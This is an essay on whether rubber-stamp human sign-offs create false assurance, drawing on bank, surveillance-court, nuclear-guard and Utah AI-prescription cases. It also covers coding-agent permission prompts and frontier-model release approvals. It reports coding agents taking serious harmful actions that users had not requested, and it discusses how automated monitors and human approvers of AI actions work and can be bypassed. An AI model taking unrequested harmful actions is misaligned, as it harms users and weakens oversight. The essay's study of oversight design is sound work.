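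These job seekers were not necessarily mistaken, however. They valued human involvement no more at a 30% error rate than at 10%, which suggests they wanted more from the human than error correction. They may have seen human involvement as a matter of respect, and preferring a human for that reason is not a false belief about safety. The choices were also hypothetical, and the descriptions didn't mention how carefully the human would work.

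Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, came closer to measuring false assurance. They asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants chose between an algorithm's predictions and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction they received, while the other could change it first.

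People who could make changes picked the algorithm 73% of the time, compared with 66% in the other group. They were also more confident in the result (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their changes made the predictions less accurate overall, and they were less likely to correct large errors than small ones. Their confidence was in their own work, though, whereas Green worries about the public's confidence in an official they never meet.

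Older studies suggest that even a token role can be persuasive. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that found people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to help much. But in a 2023 experiment by Yurrita and others, which they also cite, adding a human supervisor to an automated lending decision made no difference to how fair people thought it was. Wang and colleagues suspect that the wording matters, because their own descriptions named the human as the decision-maker. If they are right, an organisation that wants acceptance has a motive to describe its signer that way.

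The kind of decision matters too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an American experiment in which people thought algorithms and humans were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and staff evaluation. An empty sign-off would probably increase acceptance of an automated dismissal more than it would for an automated rota.

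These experiments measured an effect on acceptance and, in one case, on confidence. None compared a reviewer who reads with one who clicks "approve" in two seconds, or showed that an organisation adopted a worse system as a result. Green's fourth step is plausible but still an inference.

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval. Green opposes both banning algorithms altogether and letting them decide alone.

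This is also a checkpoint, and it could become an empty one if nobody reads the reports. But it allows closer scrutiny than approving individual cases. An agency adopts a system once and may then use it for hundreds of thousands of decisions, so reviewers could spend months on the justification. They could also ask for the catch rate, which a clerk cannot work out from a single file.

### Safeguards that rely on one another

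A sign-off can also lead people to neglect existing safeguards. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied a version of this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when American nuclear sites were hiring more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways.

Adding guards can reduce security in three ways. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every layer at once. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one traitor may be enough to defeat every layer. The second is social shirking, in which each guard does less because others are also on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Only shirking and overcompensation count as false assurance, because a common-mode error can happen even if everyone distrusts the system.

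In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) applied the argument to reviewers. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, but the mistake may have been equally hard for all of them to spot.

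People who must ask permission expect the signer to read their request, and that expectation can make the request better or worse. An officer who sees the magistrate as an obstacle may prepare a stronger application, while a tired engineer who sees the approver as a safety net may submit work without testing it. The engineer's overcompensation complicates the case for making people ask permission.

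### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling loans for the cosmetics company Revlon, had to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest. Most of the $1.8 billion in loans was not due for another three years, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The bank's software could process the transaction only as if Revlon were repaying its debt in full, so staff had to change three settings to divert the principal to an internal account.

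The contractor who prepared the payment changed one setting. A second contractor checked the payment, and a senior Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that changing that setting was enough. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning didn't show the amount, and some money was supposed to leave. Citibank sent about $900 million, roughly 115 times what it had intended.

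The approvers looked at the payment before signing. The manager replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account. The case is therefore better evidence of a common-mode error than of shirking, because a third approver who shares the misunderstanding of the first two adds no protection. A simple program that compared the outgoing total with the $7.8 million due would have caught the mistake. Having three approvers may have made such a program seem unnecessary, which would be false assurance, but that is a guess.

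The lenders also trusted the bank's controls. Some refused to return about $500 million, and in 2021 Judge Jesse Furman let them keep it, partly because they had believed the payment was deliberate. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect such a sophisticated bank of a mistake that size. An appeals court reversed him in September 2022, partly because it thought the lenders had enough warning signs to ask questions. By December Citibank had settled with all ten lenders, according to Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

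### How much shirking does it take?

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on this assumption. He tried milder versions, in which each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. Applied to people who check requests and otherwise work independently, the three versions give these chances that at least one of them catches a bad request:

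| People checking | Everyone loses 15 points per extra person | Everyone loses 15% | Everyone loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second person helps in all three versions, but adding a sixth makes little difference in two and is disastrous in the other. Bunn thought Sagan's version was the least plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, but he also said that no public data showed how strong these effects are.

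The table assumes that every extra person does some checking. If the second person signs without checking and the first relaxes by the same amount as before, the catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, 64% or 71%, depending on the version. Even slight shirking by the others makes the arrangement worse if the added signer catches nothing, but it takes a lot of shirking to outweigh the benefit of a signer who does some real checking.

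Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could make security worse through common-mode errors, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but it left the simulated system more exposed to a common-mode error. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent but not how strong they are, because the modeller chooses the numbers. Ghaffarzadegan also cites another researcher, Carroll, who argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make us feel safe.

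Software developers who supervise AI agents seem to rely on several layers in this way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For example, if a company trained its agent on users' approvals, each unread "yes" would teach the agent that the action had been acceptable, even though nobody had judged it. The next version of the agent might then take the same action more readily.

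### Approval first, fewer questions later

A sign-off may also protect an action from later scrutiny. *Shifting the FISA Paradigm*, an unsigned 2008 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, made this case against the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved almost every application. The note pointed out that the judges hear only from the government, cannot investigate the facts and are reluctant to overrule officials on national security. The government later admitted that about 75 applications contained misstatements or omissions, none of which had come to light when the court approved the applications.

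The note then argued that this kind of approval does positive harm:

1. A court order suggests that a neutral judge has looked closely at the surveillance and found it justified.
2. The judge's review is in fact much weaker than that.
3. Congress, officials with oversight duties and the public therefore ask fewer questions than they would if a politician alone had approved it.
4. An official who spies on people for political reasons can point to the order and escape the consequences.

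In an emergency, the attorney general may approve surveillance before the court does. According to the note, an attorney general who did this improperly would face far more political risk than one who had first obtained an ordinary court order for the same surveillance. The note concluded that Congress might protect liberty better by removing advance approval and relying mainly on political checks.

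Under *United States v. Leon*, a judge's approval of an ordinary search warrant has a similar effect in court. The claim that approval also has a political effect, discouraging inquiries by Congress or the public, rests mostly on argument.

Later events fit the note only partly. From 2006 the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. When newspapers revealed this in 2013, President Obama defended the programme partly by saying that federal judges oversaw it, which fits the note. But in 2015 an appeals court found that the law did not authorise the collection, and Congress voted to end it. President Bush's wiretapping had no court approval when the press exposed it in 2005. The public reaction was fierce, but in 2008 Congress legalised much of what the programme had done. Two cases can't settle the question, but secrecy seems to have protected the phone programme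 more than the judges' approval did.

### Who is actually fooled

An organisation can avoid much of this harm by describing its sign-offs accurately. If a notice says that a named employee authorises each decision but does not usually read the file, nobody has a reason to be less careful. Publishing a catch rate would help even more, as Anthropic did when it reported how few of its testers had stopped a planted command. Many organisations will be reluctant to do either, especially those with the emptiest sign-offs, because they have the most to lose. A company that admitted its reviewers don't read the files might be conceding that its decisions are solely automated, which would bring them under the legal restrictions it hoped to avoid. It might also lose the goodwill that Wang and colleagues measured.

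People close to a checkpoint often know how little it does. Utah officers knew which judges to avoid, and a fifth of the developers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they approved requests by default. Such people are unlikely to take extra risks because of a signature, but somebody else usually decides how much risk to take. Most of the employers whom the Information Commissioner's Office examined were wrong about their own hiring checks. Before the Challenger launch, Joe Kilminster's signature let a NASA manager treat the engineers' objections as settled, so the officials who made the final decision never heard about them. Even direct experience may not prevent false assurance, since Sele and Chugunova's participants felt more confident while making their own predictions worse.

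A third reply is that removing a sign-off does not automatically produce better scrutiny. When Centrelink took staff out of its debt calculations, ministers did not start examining the results more closely, and Robodebt ran for years after its faults were public. Green and the Harvard note both partly accept this point. Green wants a replacement for human oversight, and the note expects an improvement only if Congress adds several political checks. But abolishing a signature saves time and money immediately, while new audits and inquiries cost money and embarrass people, so a government may well abolish the signature and put off the audits and inquiries.

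Civil liberties groups made a similar objection while Congress was debating the change in 2006 and 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that the Senate's bill would let the government collect communications into and out of the country without prior court review or suspicion of wrongdoing. The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that later reviews by congressional subcommittees could not replace a judge's approval, especially for secret surveillance. Unlike someone whose house the police search, the target of a secret wiretap usually never finds out and so can't complain. If no judge sees the application beforehand, no one outside the government may be able to question it.

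## When the benefits outweigh the false assurance

Abolishing an empty sign-off removes the false assurance, but it also removes whatever delay, record or deterrence came with it. A rough calculation, made up for illustration and not taken from any study, shows how large those benefits must be to justify keeping the sign-off. Let *b* be the fraction by which the sign-off cuts the harm from each use of a system (earlier formulas used *b* for the share of bad requests). Let *f* be the fraction by which false assurance increases use of the system, or exposure to it. If *N* uses would each have done harm *h*, the total with the sign-off is

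*N* × (1 + *f*) × *h* × (1 − *b*)

This is less than *N* × *h* only when (1 − *b*)(1 + *f*) is below 1, or in other words when

*f* < *b* / (1 − *b*)

A sign-off that cuts harm per use by 20% still helps if false assurance raises use by less than 25%. If it cuts harm per use by only 5%, the limit falls to about 5.3%. In the previous section, the bank's signer stopped 10% of losses instead of the expected 90%, so *f* was 900% against a limit of 11%. If the bank had known the true figure, it would have raised its exposure by only that 11% and kept its losses at the level it intended.

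The formula leaves out the signer's time. At $60 an hour, an eight-second click costs 13 cents. If the average use does 10 cents of harm and the sign-off prevents a fifth of it, the click prevents two cents of harm. The formula also leaves out any good that the extra use does.

Rare catastrophes are a bigger problem. Suppose ordinary mistakes cost an average of $10 per use, and each use also has a one in a million chance of causing $20 million of damage, which adds an average of $20. A signer who stops a fifth of the ordinary mistakes and none of the catastrophes saves $2 of that $30, so the limit on *f* is about 7%. Someone who counted only the ordinary mistakes would put the limit at 25% and might expand the system so far that it did more harm than before.

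Benefits can also overlap. If delay, the record, a named signer, deterrence and dissent each cut harm by 5% independently, together they cut it by about 23%. If all five stop the same few bad requests, they cut it by only 5% in total. Adding up the benefits one by one will therefore usually overstate how much the signer reduces harm.

### Getting the benefits without a person

The best argument for abolishing the signer is that cheaper mechanisms can provide most of the same benefits. A timer can hold a payment for a day. Software can keep a legible record of who asked for what. A statute or contract can specify who pays for the damage. Since nobody thinks a timer has read the request, *f* should be close to zero.

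In Utah, some of these benefits already don't depend on a human signer. The state lets selected companies try out AI services that its licensing rules would normally forbid. One of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*, the system logs every decision for health systems and regulators to review, even though the plan is for it to authorise some refills before a doctor sees them. A second company, Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system. It also bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, so an injured patient knows whom to sue whether or not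 a doctor signed.

Human checkpoints may still be needed, since it is plausible that only a person can refuse, testify, or be the accomplice a wrongdoer has to recruit.

Refusal is the least obviously human of these benefits, because software blocks actions all the time, but a person's refusal can be harder to overrule. The automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets somewhere external. But a user can still leave that mode or run the command by hand, and an administrator can turn the mode off. President Bush also got around a refusal in 2004 by finding another lawyer to sign, but he could not turn off the objections of Justice Department officials, and their threatened resignations would have done him serious harm.

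A person can also object without being a required signer, though with less force. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained, among other things, about how late they had heard of the agreement. The board only advises, and the Utah Department of Commerce refused the request in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter may still have led the state to consult the board, because the state says that board members helped to develop the acne pilot later that year.

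The regulators continued the pilot on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal, so it was already operating safely. They were using the physicians' sign-off to answer another group's objection, which gives false assurance unless the physicians were really reviewing the renewals. Slides from the State of Utah on the pilot's early data are mildly encouraging because they report some disagreements between reviewers and the AI, and physicians who approved everything unread would have produced none. According to the slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks.

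Only a person can testify about what a log wasn't designed to record, such as the meeting in a garage where two Louisville detectives agreed on a cover story. But the witness doesn't have to be a signer. The postal inspector who exposed the false affidavit had signed nothing, and a signer who clicked without reading can say little beyond who wanted the approval and how hard they pushed. A sign-off guarantees only that at least one person was involved. Similarly, a thief needs the signer as an accomplice only if the signer sometimes looks at what they approve.

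The proposed answer also overlooks the need for someone who can receive a warning. A 24-hour timer runs out even if the customer has phoned to say that the payment is a fraud. Meeting this need doesn't require a signature on every payment, since one employee with a stop button could cover thousands. But if nobody does anything, the payment goes ahead with a stop button, whereas it waits with a sign-off. The sign-off is safer if the person with the button might be asleep, or too frightened of the boss to press it.

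The objection therefore succeeds completely against an automatic signer, who never refuses, notices nothing and can't respond to a warning. It is much weaker against a signer who would stop if warned, especially when each action is serious enough to justify waiting for a signature.

### Permission prompts for a coding agent

Coding agents ask for many approvals, and most of them matter little. Anthropic tried its automated check on the same planted commands that its testers had seen, and the software blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the software missed. If all the commands were equally harmful, adding human approval to the software would cut the remaining harm by 5.2%, and *f* would have to stay below 5.5% for the prompts to be worth having. The prompts would do net harm if developers gave the agent even slightly riskier work because they believed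 a human was watching.

Removing the prompts also raises use because the tool becomes more convenient. Business users who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. If both figures held for all sessions, total harm would fall by about half despite the extra use. They may not hold, because flagged sessions are unusual and the early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. But the gap is large enough that total harm would still fall even if the figures were off by a good deal.

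Developers who drop the prompts mainly lose the limit on speed. Nuro, one of the companies that uses the automated check, runs research agents overnight and has finished code to review by morning. With prompts, those agents might have waited all night for an answer. Software can keep the log with or without prompts. Naming the signer added little, because the developer who approves a command usually started the agent and is responsible for it anyway. The prompts also hardly deterred misuse, since a developer who wants to misuse the agent can approve its requests.

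The change increased checking for some users. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them first. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The automated check ignores the broadest rules and examines the commands they would have let through.

People also still have the chance to refuse, and it is more useful because they see fewer requests and a much larger share of them are worth reading. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

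### Approving the release of a frontier model

A company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems, makes few release decisions, but each could affect millions of people. If it releases ten models a year and five executives each spend a full week reviewing every one, the reviews take 50 weeks of work, about what one full-time employee works in a year. The time that approvals take is a strong argument against permission prompts, but it hardly matters for release decisions.

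A release review can, in principle, provide most of these benefits. A review that lasts weeks gives staff time to find a fault or raise an objection. It also produces a written case for release, and everybody involved knows who signs off. It is weak at deterrence, because the executives who approve a release often want it to happen and may own shares that would rise in value. Executives who share in the gains are poor candidates to stop one another.

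The most valuable benefit of a required sign-off is that the signer can refuse. Only a few people can approve a release, so a company can't easily replace a signer who refuses without colleagues noticing. A required approval also gives employees a simple fact to report if someone skips it, as happened with the joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up. A company could drop the sign-off and still keep the delay and the documents by releasing models on a fixed date unless someone objected. But a worried researcher would then have to start a dispute to stop a release.

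The break-even test is almost useless for executive sign-off on model releases. If each release had a one in a hundred chance of serious failure, a company with ten releases a year would see one every ten years on average. It could not tell from experience whether the sign-off had cut the risk by 5% or 50%. It also could not easily tell how much sooner or more widely it released models because executives had approved them. Evidence from officials who use risk scores may not apply well either, since those officials rarely have weeks to review a case.

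The decision has to rest on argument, and the stronger argument is for keeping the sign-off. It takes little effort and gives the signer a chance to refuse, which would be hard to replace. However, governments or customers may treat the signature as proof of safety and ask fewer questions of their own. The signature also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company before release.

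### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and removes the human signer in stages. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and an AI system chooses a treatment. The system can select only from pre-approved treatments and cannot prescribe oral medication, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

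A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes for the next group, which in some accounts runs up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes two physicians independently approving each of the first 100, then reviews at least weekly, then a monthly check of a 10% sample plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample.

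The table sets out what each stage should preserve, judging by the more detailed ABC account.

| Benefit | Approval beforehand | Every case reviewed afterwards | Sample reviewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each prescription waits for two doctors | None | None |
| Limit on volume | Set by the doctors' hours | Weak, since reviews can fall behind | Almost none |
| Record | A medical opinion on every case | The same, but later | A medical opinion on a minority of cases |
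| Someone to answer | Doctors and company | Mainly the company | The company |
| Deterrence of careless prescribing by the company | Doctors see every case first | A doctor sees every case eventually | A doctor sees about one case in ten |
| Refusal | Doctors can block the treatment | A doctor can only stop or change it | The same, in the cases a doctor sees |

Acne patients probably don't need most of the benefits that are lost when doctors review only a 10% sample of prescriptions. Few people choose a face cream on a dangerous impulse, so delay does little for them, and a doctor who finds a poor choice a week later can usually still correct it. Sampling is also fairly good at catching repeated mistakes. If 20 prescriptions in a month share the same mistake, a 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one. But it would miss a single dangerous prescription 90% of the time,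 so it matters that doctors also review every reported side effect.

The rule for moving between stages is more worrying. ABC News reports that Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. But a physician who approves everything unread agrees with the AI 100% of the time. Careless reviewing would help the company pass the test, and the state would take the result as evidence that the AI needed less supervision. Requiring no serious adverse events is only a partial safeguard. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 200, there would still be a 61% chance that it seriously harmed none of the first 100.

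Using two independent physicians makes this less likely, unless both see the AI's choice first and tend to accept it. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, so at least one of the reviewers has a reason to want it to succeed. None of this shows that the reviews are careless. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, and the AI may be good at a fairly easy task. But agreement could also be high because the doctors weren't paying attention, and the rate alone can't rule that out.

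The state's written approval is also a checkpoint, and a more promising one than the review of individual prescriptions. It comes up only when the pilot is ready to move on, the officials earn nothing from the subscriptions, and a refusal keeps the existing supervision in place. Its value depends on the officials having better evidence than the agreement rate.

### Designing a better sign-off

Organisations can reduce *f* without changing the signer by saying publicly what the signer does not check. Suppose a sign-off cuts harm per use by 5% but false assurance raises use by 10%, so that total harm rises by 4.5%. If an honest notice reduces the extra use to 2%, total harm falls by about 3%. Utah has tried something like this. Its Department of Commerce tells the public that its agreements with companies are not an endorsement or approval of their technology, and Nolla's agreement forbids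 advertising that implies one. ASCO AI in Oncology still reported that Nolla had "received regulatory approval". A disclaimer probably has to appear wherever people see the signature, and it should name the missing checks, such as whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that a state can't waive federal rules, so Utah's agreement leaves that question open.

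Written reasons make people think twice about weak requests and give investigators something to check. The FBI's experience tentatively supports requiring them. An AI agent can produce a persuasive paragraph with no effort, so its requests should instead include facts that someone can verify, such as which files a script will delete. Signers can also put their own judgment in writing. If Nolla's physicians recorded their choice of treatment before seeing the AI's, agreement between them would mean much more.

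Random assignment stops people from sending their worst requests to the most lenient signer. The best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, where some plants stopped choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Utah could do the same by drawing reviewing physicians at random from a pool of qualified doctors whom the state pays from a common fund.

Planted test cases can measure the catch rate, which approval and agreement rates can't. The state could slip 20 invented patients with plainly wrong treatments into the first stage of the acne pilot. A physician who approved everything would approve all 20, while one who caught 80% of such errors would miss about four. The tests also give signers a reason to read requests. Say one request in 50 is a test, a careful reader spots half of the tests, and missing one costs the signer $1,000. Reading a request is then worth $10 to the signer, twice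 as much as in the earlier example, where the signer feared only blame for a real disaster. The tests must be harmless if approved, as Anthropic's were, and hard to tell from real requests.

Refusals need protection because saying yes is usually easier. In the acne pilot, each disagreement counts against the company's 95% target, so a physician who depends on the company may hesitate to record one. The target should count only disagreements that an outside reviewer upholds, and the company should have no say over whether the physician keeps the job. Doctronic's pilot already does part of this. Its reviewers use an established scoring method to assess the risk of every disagreement between the AI and a clinician. The regulators gave the licensing board less encouragement, thanking its members for their letter but adding in a footnote that such letters may only come out of public meetings.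 That rule may promote openness, but it also makes it harder to object quickly.

Finally, somebody other than the signer should read the log. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, which can halt or change a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. An auditor can see patterns across a thousand cases that a signer with ten seconds can't. Utah added third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. Nolla's agreement also allows the company to share de-identified data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted. Nolla's monthly reports are less informative. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, they cover information such as the number of patients and the outcomes that the company has observed. If neither Nolla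 nor its physicians noticed that the AI was choosing the wrong cream for a certain kind of skin, the error would not appear in the reports, and an auditor would have to examine the cases to find it.
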